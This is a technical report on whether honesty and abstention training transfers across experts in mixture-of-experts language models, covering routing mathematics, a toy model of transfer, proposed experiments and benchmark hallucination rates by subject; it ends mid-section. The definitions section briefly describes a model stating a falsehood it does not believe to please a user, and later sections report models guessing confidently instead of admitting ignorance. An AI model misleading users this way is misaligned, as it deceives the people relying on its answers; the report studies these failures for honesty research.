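# Whether honesty and abstention transfer across experts in mixture-of-experts language models

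## How sparse models route tokens, and what transfer of honesty would mean

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model sends each token, a word or a piece of a word, through only a few of many small parallel networks called experts. It is also called a sparse model, in contrast to a dense model, in which every token passes through all the parameters of every layer. This lets developers enlarge a model without a matching rise in computation per token. Suppose a developer trains a sparse model on medical questions until it answers "I don't know" whenever it lacks the knowledge. A legal question may pass through different experts, so the model may or may not also say "I don't know" when it lacks legal knowledge.

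The question matters because many leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are sparse. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists hardly any large dense releases from autumn 2026, and Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes an almost unanimous move to sparse designs among leading Chinese models. It also matters because models are trained to admit ignorance on only some subjects, and this training tends to use only a few question and response formats, according to the survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024).

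### The mixture-of-experts layer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, gives each token a vector (a list of numbers, often a few thousand long) and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

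An MoE layer keeps the attention part and swaps the single feed-forward network for N smaller ones, the experts, plus a router that picks among them. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, set out the computation. The router, a learned linear map, takes the token's vector h and produces one score for each expert. A softmax, which exponentiates every score and divides by the total, turns the scores into positive weights g_1(h) to g_N(h) that add up to one. The layer keeps the k experts with the largest weights and skips the rest. Each selected expert E_i processes the vector, and the layer multiplies each output by that expert's weight and adds up the results. The sum then joins the residual stream, a step that Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026) include in their version of the formula in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*. Slightly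 simplified, it reads:

h′ = h + Σ g_i(h) · E_i(h), summed over the k selected experts i

Here h is the token's vector after attention; the router and the experts read a normalised copy of it.

Suppose a toy layer has four experts, k = 2, and router scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a token. The softmax gives weights of about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the layer adds 0.64 · E_1(h) + 0.24 · E_2(h) to the stream. The layer doesn't run experts 3 and 4 for this token, and they get no direct training signal from it. In the variant that Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models*, the layer discards the low scores before the softmax, so the two remaining weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, which add up to one.

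The router makes this selection separately for every token at every MoE layer, and a token's route is the set of experts selected at each layer. OLMoE-1B-7B selects 8 of 64 experts in each of its 16 layers, which allows about 4.4 billion different selections per layer. "The medical experts" is therefore a loose phrase, because a medical question has many tokens and many routes. It may differ from a legal question in how often each expert is selected. Developers also train with a load-balancing loss, which penalises sending most tokens to a few experts, but Zhang and colleagues warn that enforcing balance may reduce specialisation.

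Qwen3-30B-A3B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a larger example. According to *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026), it has 48 layers and selects 8 of 128 experts in each. Some other designs add shared experts, which every token uses. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) explains that shared experts can serve many tasks, leaving the routed ones for selective use. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one of the models in *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025), has two shared experts.

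| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | none | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | none | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 2 | 15.7 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 64 | 8 | 8 | 57 billion | 14 billion |

Developers have not settled on whether to use shared experts. Muennighoff and colleagues found them ineffective and left them out, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Qwen dropped them after the previous generation. In Raschka's catalogue, Kimi K3.1 Pro of November 2026 has two shared experts and 896 routed ones, while an 816-billion-parameter model that Meta released in October has no shared experts.

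### Where fine-tuning can leave a behaviour

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, and can change any parameter that the developer does not freeze. In a sparse model, the changes that lead it to admit ignorance could therefore occur in several parts of the network.

The embeddings assign each token its starting vector, and a matching output matrix turns the final vector into next-token probabilities. Changing the output matrix to favour the opening words of "I don't know" would affect every subject, though rather crudely. Attention also handles every token, and could learn to carry a sign of unfamiliarity from the name of a drug or statute to the position where the answer begins. Shared experts, in models that have them, also process tokens from every subject.

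A change to a routed expert affects only the tokens that pass through it. Less obviously, training could leave every expert unchanged and alter the router, so that it sends tokens with weak recall to experts whose output already favours declining to answer. Every expert reads from and writes to the residual stream, but the stream doesn't store anything learned in training, because the model computes it anew for each text.

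The published sizes of Qwen3-30B-A3B and OLMoE-1B-7B imply that the routed experts hold most of each model's parameters, but a much smaller share of those that any one token uses. A token in Qwen3-30B-A3B uses one sixteenth of the routed experts, so the 27.2 billion gap between the total and active parameter counts is the other fifteen sixteenths. The routed experts therefore hold about 29 billion of the 30.5 billion parameters. The remaining 1.5 billion or so make up nearly half of the parameters that each token uses. The same calculation for OLMoE-1B-7B gives 6.4 billion parameters in the experts and 0.5 billion outside them, and that 0.5 billion is more than a third of what one token uses.

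### Accuracy, honesty, calibration, abstention and safety refusal

People use "honest" to describe several distinct properties of a model. Accuracy is agreement between a model's answers and the facts, so an accurate model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. Honesty is agreement between what a model asserts and what it internally represents as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. A model that represents Sydney as the capital and answers "Sydney" is honest but wrong, while one that represents Canberra as the capital and answers "Sydney" to please a user is dishonest.

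*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines an answer as honest if and only if it is the value that the agent's own beliefs make most probable. Even a model that knows very little can always be honest in this sense, but a wild guess can also qualify. If a model gives its best candidate a 10% chance and every other candidate less, stating that candidate without qualification counts as honest. Questions about admitting ignorance need a wider definition, so honesty here also covers what the model conveys about its own lack of knowledge.

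A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right. Abstention means declining to answer, or answering "I don't know", because the model lacks the knowledge or the question has no answer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) gives the example of asking who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. Wen and colleagues describe the usual way to link calibration and abstention, which is to estimate the model's confidence and have it abstain below some threshold. Without a threshold, a well-calibrated model may still answer everything. Saying "I don't know" is dishonest if the model does represent the answer.

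A safety refusal is when a model declines a request because it is harmful, such as a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. Wen and colleagues count such refusals as a kind of abstention. The narrower definition used here excludes them, because a model may decline to explain lock-picking even though it represents the procedure well.

Testing honesty requires some access to what the model represents as true. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the concept operationally undefined where researchers lack that access. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) avoids the problem by assuming that when a commonly used model answers a general-knowledge question wrongly, it more likely made something up than learned a false belief. That assumption is reasonable for trivia but seems less reasonable for medicine or law, where a model may have learned a common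 misconception from its training text. Most experiments on abstention measure behaviour and don't establish whether a wrong answer was made up or believed.

A model can also score well by never answering. *Truthful AI* (2021) notes that a system with no beliefs that makes no statements satisfies every definition of honesty and truthfulness. Such a model would also have a hallucination rate of zero, because that rate is wrong answers as a share of wrong answers plus abstentions. Itai and colleagues therefore report both the share of questions needing abstention on which the model abstains and the share of answerable questions on which it abstains anyway. Showing that abstention has transferred to law requires both figures.

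### Why evidence about safety refusal is only indirect

Most research into what happens inside a model when it declines to answer concerns harmful requests. Two studies from 2026 indicate how far those findings apply to abstention.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: one beyond the model's knowledge, one harmful, and an innocuous counterpart to each. For both kinds of refusal, they took the average difference between the model's internal vectors on the refused prompts and on the counterparts. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar (1 would mean identical, 0 unrelated). Itai and colleagues computed a direction for each cause of abstention, then added it to or subtracted it from the vectors in a small model's middle layers.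 A direction computed for one cause also shifted abstention for the others.

So the two behaviours share some machinery, but the overlap is lopsided. Son and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it also separated unanswerable from answerable prompts with 80 to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on these knowledge prompts managed only 58 to 63% on the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. Findings about safety are therefore a better guide to abstention than the reverse, though only up to a point.

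It is too early to extend this point to sparse models, because both studies used dense models, which have no routing. Both also represented missing knowledge mostly with invented or otherwise unsupported people and things, which are an easier case than a real drug interaction that the model never learned. Safety refusal and abstention also have different triggers. Harm is often recognizable from the request alone, whereas ignorance depends on what the model has stored, which varies by subject and, in a sparse model, may be in different experts. If a safety refusal survived a change of route, it would be more plausible that abstention does too, but this would not be shown.

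### The two views and their predictions

The route-bound view is that a trained disposition sits in particular experts or routes and weakens when tokens go to other experts. The best argument for it starts from abstention, which requires a check on whether the model has the relevant knowledge. If medical facts sit largely in the experts that medical tokens use, training could most easily build that check in the same experts. Legal tokens routed elsewhere would then not pass through it. The experts have enough capacity for this, since they hold over nine tenths of the parameters in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The view requires both that the disposition sits in routed experts and that medicine and law use different experts at the tokens where the model settles whether to answer. The second condition may fail, because an expert can specialise in a behaviour instead of a subject, as the work on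 context faithfulness (keeping to the text supplied in the prompt) proposes. If the router selected an "I don't know" expert in every subject, the disposition would sit in an expert and still transfer.

The shared-disposition view holds that the habit of abstaining lies in components that all routes share. The strongest argument for it is that the model may already carry a general signal of unfamiliarity in the residual stream. Fine-tuning on the medical examples would then only have to connect that signal to the words "I don't know", through attention or the output matrix, and this connection would have no medical content. The point at which the model decides whether to answer may also be similar across subjects, because the last tokens before an answer are often the same formatting marks.

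Suppose a developer trains a model to abstain on medicine and tests it on law. The hallucination rate starts at 80% in both subjects, and training brings the medical rate down to 30%. If the disposition is shared, the legal rate should also fall to near 30%, with little loss on legal questions the model could already answer. If it is route-bound, the legal rate should stay close to 80%.

A legal rate stuck at 80% would not settle the matter, however, because abstention can fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to experts. Wen and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether it transfers. The paper introducing R-tuning, a method of fine-tuning on examples of declining, argued that the skill is independent of the task, while Feng and colleagues found that such training generalised poorly across domains and models. Neither finding depended on routing. The route-bound view must therefore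 predict that a sparse model transfers less than a comparable dense model trained on the same examples, and that transfer is weaker for questions whose tokens use fewer of the experts changed by training. For example, if the tokens of a legal question about surgical negligence pass through many of the experts that medical training changed, the model should say "I don't know" more readily than it does to an equally hard question about land registration whose tokens do not. On the shared-disposition view, overlap in experts should make no difference between equally hard questions.

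## What the mathematics of training predicts

When a developer trains a mixture-of-experts model to say "I don't know" on medical questions, how much that behaviour transfers to legal questions depends partly on how much of the weight change is in the routed experts and how much is in the rest of the model.

### Which parameters a training example changes

To fine-tune a model, a developer runs an example through it and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model gave the desired next token a low probability. Backpropagation then computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. Training then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A parameter that was not used in the computation has a gradient of zero, so it does not change.

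For one token, the chain rule gives the gradient for the parameters θ_i of expert i:

gradient = [1 if the router selected i, otherwise 0] · g_i(h) · ∂loss/∂h′ · ∂E_i(h)/∂θ_i

Here g_i(h) is the expert's gate, or its weight in the mix. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) average this gradient over a training set. If the router selects an expert for a share p of the tokens, the expert's average gradient over all tokens is p times its average over the tokens it processes. The gradient of an always-active expert is not scaled down this way, and it includes contributions from every subject. When He, Ding and colleagues made two experts permanently active, those two consistently had larger gradients than the routed experts.

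Attention, the embeddings, the output matrix and the router are always active too, so every example changes them.

However, a training example has many tokens. Even if the loss comes only from the words "I don't know", the gradient runs back through attention to the experts that processed the question's tokens. If Qwen3-30B-A3B picked 8 of its 128 experts at random for each token, 50 tokens would reach about 96% of the experts in a layer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* that real routing is more concentrated. Two subjects probably still share at least one expert, though.

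### Why top-k selection blocks gradients

The router selects the k experts with the highest scores, so a small change in one score usually doesn't change which experts run. In the earlier layer with four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2, raising expert 3's score from 0 to 0.9 doesn't change the selection. Once the score passes 1, expert 3 replaces expert 2 and the output jumps. The derivative of the selection is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. Standard training treats the selected set as fixed, and *Router Drift Control* (2026) notes that the resulting gradients hold only away from points where the selection changes.

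Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, derive what the router can learn under this rule. If s_j is the score of expert j and m is the weighted mix of the selected experts' outputs, then:

∂loss/∂s_j = [1 if the router selected j, otherwise 0] · g_j · ∂loss/∂m · (E_j(h) − m)

In models that apply the softmax after selection, a gradient step raises a selected expert's score if moving the mix towards its output would lower the loss. The step doesn't change an unselected expert's score, and it provides no information about whether that expert would have done better. In OLMoE, the softmax covers all 64 experts, so an unselected expert's score also gets a gradient, because raising it would shrink the weights of the selected experts. But this gradient doesn't depend on what the unselected expert would have output.

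The load-balancing loss contains no information about when to abstain. Yoon and colleagues show that its gradient depends only on the router's scores and on how often the router picks each expert. The loss may still push medical tokens towards rarely used experts.

One exception to this rule is DenseMixer, a fine-tuning method that runs every expert during training and ignores the selection when it computes the router's gradient. *ProbMoE* (2026) describes this approximation. It lets the router learn something about all the experts, but when He and colleagues tested DenseMixer on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it took 2.4 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

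### A toy model of transfer

The toy model below is an illustration made for this text, and its numbers are not measurements. It has one layer and an abstention score, and a higher score makes "I don't know" more likely:

score = a·h + Σ g_i v_i·h, summed over the selected experts

The vector a stands for everything that all tokens use, and v_i stands for the contribution of expert i. Training consists of one gradient step that raises the score on a question from domain A, with the gates held fixed. The step adds a multiple of h_A to a, and g_i(A) times that amount to v_i for each expert that A uses. The gate then counts again when the layer weights the expert's output, so each expert's effect on A is proportional to the square of its gate. Dividing the rise in the score on a question from domain B by the rise on A gives:

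gain on B relative to A = ρ · (1 + Σ g_i(A) g_i(B)) / (1 + Σ g_i(A)²)

The upper sum covers only the experts that A and B share. The factor ρ = h_A·h_B / |h_A|² measures how similar the two questions' vectors are, and equals their cosine similarity when the vectors have the same length.

Suppose each token uses two experts with gates of 0.5, and ρ is 0.6. If a step's change in a adds 1 to A's score, each of A's experts adds 0.25, for a total of 1.5. On B, the change in a adds 0.6 and each expert in common adds 0.15. With no experts in common, the relative gain is 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.40.

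| Parts trained | No experts in common | One in common | Two in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the router | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Routed experts only | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Shared part (a) only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

In the toy model, B gets two thirds of the largest possible gain when training changes both kinds of component, even though B uses no trained expert. If training changes only routed experts, B gains nothing, as the route-bound view predicts. *Theory on Mixture-of-Experts in Continual Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyses a similar case, in which a linear model has no shared part and sends each whole task to one expert. The other experts don't change, which limits how much the model forgets of earlier tasks but would also stop a newly learned habit of abstaining from spreading to them.

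Using more experts per token weakens the effect of routing. With eight experts and equal gates of 1/8, each expert adds 1/64 to A's score, for a total of 0.125, compared with 1 from the shared part. If B shares no experts with A, the gain on B is then ρ / 1.125, or 0.89ρ. OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B both use eight experts per token, so by this estimate they should show almost full transfer even between subjects that use entirely different experts.

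### What the toy leaves out

The figure of 0.89ρ depends heavily on the scale of the gates. Under plain gradient descent, the size of an expert's step is proportional to its gate, as in the equations of *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026). But developers commonly fine-tune with AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of its recent gradients and so largely cancels the effect of a constant gate. If the gates no longer affected the step size, the eight experts would together add 1 to A's score instead of 0.125, and the gain with no experts in common would fall from 0.89ρ to 0.5ρ. The toy model also gives the shared part the same scale as one expert, only for simplicity.

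Real models are nonlinear, and a model either abstains or answers. Suppose the model abstains on a question only if its score rises by at least 1, and training raises the score on A by 2. In the two-expert toy model, B's score rises by 0.8 if A and B share no experts and by 1.2 if they share two. The model would never abstain on B in the first case and always would in the second, although B's gains are 0.40 and 0.60 of A's. Experiments should therefore record the probability of the abstaining words as well as the number of abstentions. The toy model also learns from a single question and would raise the score of any similar one, including questions the model can answer.

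In a model with many layers, a change in one layer alters the input to every later layer, and attention spreads the change to other tokens. As in the toy model, if a developer trains only routed experts and no token of a legal question selects a trained expert in any layer, the model's output on that question can't change. But if even one token selects a trained expert in one of Qwen3's 48 layers, the effect can reach the position where the answer begins.

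### How a changed router can create or remove transfer

The toy model's most serious omission is the router. A router holds one vector per expert and scores a token by taking the dot product of that vector with h. Raising an expert's score on A therefore raises its score on B by ρ times as much.

Suppose the four scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 belong to a legal token, and medical training has made expert 3 more likely to abstain. If that training also raised expert 3's score on medical tokens by 2, its score on the legal token rises by 1.2 and overtakes expert 2's. The router now sends the legal token to expert 3, and the model outputs "I don't know". A test that counted only abstentions would suggest that the experts share a disposition to abstain, even though only expert 3 has it. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) describes how such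 a shift can reinforce itself. The router favours an expert with a slight advantage on a token, and the expert then improves on the tokens it receives.

The same shift can remove transfer if expert 2 was the one that had learned to abstain, because the router sent legal tokens to expert 2 before training and stops doing so when expert 3 takes its place.

Both effects are plausible in real models, because He and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning altered routing significantly. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the final layer's router, less than 0.001% of the parameters, and slightly improved two sparse models' results on competition mathematics. They also compared the router's choice with 32 alternative routes at individual tokens of correct solutions. Where the alternatives gave the correct next token a probability of 50% or less on average, the best route beat the router's choice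 by 20.4 percentage points. Picking the best of 33 routes afterwards guarantees some gap, but the router's choice was the best only 0.8% of the time, compared with the 3% expected by chance. Routing may therefore matter most where a model's predictions are uncertain, which is also where it should abstain, although a hard step in a calculation differs from a missing fact.

### Measurements that would separate the two views

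Overlap between the routes for A and B should be measured at each layer as the sum of g_i(A) g_i(B) over the experts they share, because a plain count of those experts ignores how much weight each has. Only the route-bound view predicts more abstention where the overlap is greater, but this test may be too weak after ordinary fine-tuning. With eight equal gates, the gain in the toy model rises only from 0.89ρ with no overlap to ρ with full overlap, so finding no effect would be only weak evidence against that view. The test is stronger if the developer trains only the routed experts, because the gain then rises from 0 to ρ.

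**Results with routing frozen.** Routes can change even when the router's parameters are frozen, because training changes other parts of the model that produce the router's inputs. Researchers can keep the routes fixed by recording and replaying them, as they already do in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs. *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records the experts selected for every token at every layer and reuses them in the update. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that GRPO, a common algorithm, needs replay to converge normally on a sparse model. To test transfer, a researcher could record the original model's routes on legal questions and force the fine-tuned model to follow them. If the extra abstention in law disappears, rerouting caused it, and if it remains, it comes from the shared parts or from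 experts that legal questions already used.

If the developer freezes the router and every routed expert and trains only the shared parts, the gain on B in the toy model is exactly ρ, whatever the overlap. This helps separate transfer failures caused by routing from those that occur because the model represents the two subjects too differently. The gain from full training divided by the gain from shared-only training is 0.67, 0.83 and 1 when the subjects have zero, one and two experts in common.

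This test works only if the shared parts can learn the behaviour, which seems likely. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-V2-Lite on several specialised tasks, on which it had averaged 33.8. Training only the most relevant routed experts raised the average to 49.4, and training everything except the routed experts raised it to 49.0. The second option reduced general ability more, by 2.4 points against 0.9, as one would expect if changes to shared parts affect every subject. It also trained the router, so it doesn't exactly match the test described here. *ST-MoE* (2022), which used an older design with experts in only a quarter of the layers, found that training the experts alone worked much worse than training the rest.

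Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, found a larger difference across three newer models. Training only attention lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, by 10.4 points, while training small changes to each expert's weights, along with the router, raised it by 0.8. But a trainable branch that ran alongside the experts for every token lowered the score by only 3.3 points, so the loss depends on more than whether the trained weights process every token. Lost accuracy is also only a rough proxy for how well abstention transfers.

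Training only the shared parts can show that they are able to carry the disposition between subjects, but ordinary fine-tuning may still store it in the experts. To test this, a researcher could fine-tune the whole model and then restore either the routed experts or the shared parts to their values from before fine-tuning, much as *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) did with a router. If the route-bound view is right, restoring the experts under replayed routes would remove most of the new abstention, in medicine as well as law.

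## Hallucination and abstention rates by subject in released models

If abstention depends on particular experts, a sparse model might readily admit ignorance in some subjects and make up answers in others. This pattern would show up in counts of wrong answers and abstentions on hard questions from several subjects. In the available results for released models, these rates vary widely by subject. However, they also vary in dense models, and even a model that applies the same rule for abstaining in every subject will hallucinate more in some subjects than in others.

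### The Omniscience benchmark

The broadest test by subject comes from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system using GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. Each question has one short answer, such as the county that contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. The tested model has no search tools. It is instructed to give only the answer and told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

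Another model then grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses with each grade, the two main measures are:

net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

This hallucination rate differs slightly from the one this report usually uses because its denominator includes partially correct answers. A model that declined every question would get a net score of 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the first round of testing.

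Only three of those 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Grok 4 therefore answered about 39 of every 100 questions incorrectly, and GPT-5 about 49. Claude 4.5 Haiku was much less accurate, at 16%, but its hallucination rate was only 26%. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less.

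Net scores have risen a lot since November 2025, when the best was 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard later listed GPT-6 Astra at 44. In October 2026 the company moved to a new version with 3,000 questions. The *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results, which predate Claude Fable 5.2, put Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

These models reach similar scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its net score implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong, or roughly two thirds of those it fails to answer correctly. The figure is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of these models.

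### Differences between domains

No model led in every domain in the first round. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in the other two domains. Weaker models' rankings also varied by domain. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. But The Decoder, a technology news site, observed that Google's models appeared to be the weakest of the major commercial ones in every category. A general tendency to guess could explain this, since Jackson and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash was in the top ten for accuracy but hallucinated often.

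These rankings alone are weak evidence about abstention, because the net score combines how much a model knows with how often it guesses. A model can lead in law because it knows more law or because it guesses less. Artificial Analysis also rescales the scores in its domain chart so that the best model in each domain is green and the worst is red. The chart therefore shows how a model compares with other models in law, but not whether it hallucinates more in law than in health.

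Artificial Analysis' *Legal Index* scores accuracy and non-hallucination in law separately, then combines them, weighted at 30% and 15% respectively, with scores for reasoning, long documents and work with software tools. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with 63, but a composite score can't show how readily a model abstains on legal questions.

A model's overall hallucination rate limits how much the rate can vary by domain. If the questions that Gemini 4 Argon failed to answer correctly were split evenly across the six domains, its hallucination rate would be at most about 24% in any domain, even if all its wrong answers fell in that one. It would then have avoided a wrong answer on at least three quarters of such questions in every domain. This is good evidence that a model can abstain across many subjects, but not evidence of transfer, because Google may have trained Argon to abstain in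 all of them.

The news site Aigazine reports net scores by programming language. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 56 in Python and 50 in JavaScript, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 34 and 56. Harder questions in one language should have lowered both models' scores there, so the opposite patterns suggest that the models differ in what they know about each language or in how willing they are to guess about it. A net score can't separate these two explanations.

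Sampling error also grows as subjects get narrower. If 3,000 questions were spread evenly, each domain would have 500 and each topic about 71. For a model that misses 60% of them and has a true hallucination rate of 40%, the measured rate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points in a domain and about 15 in a topic.

### How one policy produces unequal rates

Even exact rates for each subject would not show whether a model guesses at lower confidence in one subject than in another. Suppose a calibrated model answers when its confidence is at least 0.5 and otherwise abstains, whatever the subject. Suppose also that in subject A its confidence is 0.9 on 70 questions and 0.2 on 30, while in subject B it is 0.9 on 30 questions, 0.6 on 40 and 0.2 on 30.

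| | Subject A | Subject B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 70 | 70 |
| Right | 63 | 51 |
| Wrong | 7 | 19 |
| Abstentions | 30 | 30 |
| Hallucination rate | 7/37 = 19% | 19/49 = 39% |

The model abstains 30 times in each subject and follows the same rule in both, but its hallucination rate is twice as high in B. The whole difference comes from the 40 questions on which it has only partial knowledge. A reader who saw only the last row might conclude that training had made the model honest in A but not in B.

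The reverse error is also possible, because two subjects can have similar rates under different policies. Suppose the model becomes more cautious in B alone and declines half of the questions at 0.6. It then gives 11 wrong answers and abstains 50 times, so its rate in B is 11/61, or 18%, almost the same as in the other subject.

To compare abstention policies, a researcher would need to compare abstention rates on questions where the model is equally confident. The researcher could estimate confidence by asking the same question many times, without the option to abstain, and counting how often the model gives the same answer. Artificial Analysis runs each Omniscience question once, which is enough for a ranking but not for estimating confidence this way. The researcher would also need to check calibration. If a model's legal answers are right only 40% of the time when its confidence is 0.6,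 a uniform threshold will produce too many wrong legal answers because the confidence estimate is too high, not because the model is less willing to abstain.

Question difficulty causes a similar problem. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the new version of Omniscience leaves out saturated questions, which no longer separate the models. Most models score lower as a result, though they haven't changed. Filtering questions this way can also make difficulty vary between domains. Jackson and colleagues tested each question on models from many laboratories to make sure the set was hard enough. If those models knew more medicine than law, the filter may have left health with more obscure questions than law.

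### Abstention when a question has no answer

Some of these problems disappear when the questions are unanswerable. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that mix answerable questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. The model should abstain however much veterinary medicine it knows, so recall avoids the difficulty in the example of subjects A and B.

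Kirichenko and colleagues sort the questions into six scenarios:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question rests on a false premise
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal views
- the background information lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

A response counts as an abstention if it avoids a definite answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or pointing out what is missing. A small language model classifies the responses, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

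Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of "known unknowns" to close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. The two sets differ in scenario as well as subject, so the gap may not reflect a weakness in medicine. Models generally handled questions to which nobody knows the answer but did much worse on the other five scenarios. Attributing a low score to a subject therefore requires varying subject and scenario separately.

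Sparse routing can't explain most of this unevenness, because seven of the ten models in the main comparison are dense (four versions of Llama, Qwen 2.5 32B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B). Google has described Gemini 1.5 Pro as a mixture-of-experts model, and OpenAI has not disclosed the architecture of GPT-4o or o1. Qwen 2.5 32B had one of the two best averages, but its recall still varied widely between scenarios. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked fairly high but was close to Qwen 2.5 32B and even to Llama 3.1 8B, though one sparse model is too few for a comparison.

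The training data offer a better explanation for some of the gaps. Kirichenko and colleagues tracked recall across the fine-tuning of Tülu 3, a series of dense models whose developers released a copy after each stage. Imitating example responses and then learning from human preferences tended to raise recall in most scenarios, but recall fell on questions that lacked a necessary detail, with a sharp drop during the imitation stage. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training set contained few such prompts. If they are right, abstention can fail to transfer from one kind of question to another even in a model without experts.

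They also found that training models to reason at length before answering made abstention worse. They compared two such models with the ordinary models they were built from: s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B, and DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B. Abstention fell by 24% on average. All four models are dense, though the larger DeepSeek-R1, which generated the training examples for the DeepSeek distillation, is sparse. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on mathematics and science, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse.

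Developers aim reasoning training mainly at subjects such as mathematics, coding and science, yet abstention declined on all the datasets, including those about other subjects. In these dense models, an unwanted increase in willingness to answer therefore spread well beyond the material that the training emphasised. The models also often expressed uncertainty while reasoning and then gave a definite answer, so the failure in those cases was in moving from doubt to an answer rather than in detecting the problem. On the shared-disposition view, that step is much the same in every subject, but a similar test on a sparse model would be needed to draw any conclusion about experts.

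An instruction that described when to abstain raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models. Released models can therefore abstain more often than they do by default, and a benchmark's wording affects how often they abstain.

### What developers report

Developers publish their own figures in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports GPT-5.2 Thinking's factual errors by subject. OpenAI ran the model on prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, and a second model with web access checked the responses. With browsing on, the hallucination rate was below 1% in all five subjects: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events.

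This result is much less informative about abstention than it looks. OpenAI measures errors as a share of claims or of responses, so correct statements count in the denominator. Suppose a model gets 97 questions right and 2 wrong, and abstains on one. About 2% of its answers are wrong, but under the definition used here, which excludes correct answers, its hallucination rate is 2/3, or 67%. Browsing also lets the model look up what it doesn't know, which removes much of the need to abstain. Because OpenAI has not disclosed whether GPT-5.2 is sparse, even a large gap between law and finance would not be evidence about experts.

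In a more revealing test from the same card, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about scientific charts and measured how often the model tried to answer anyway.

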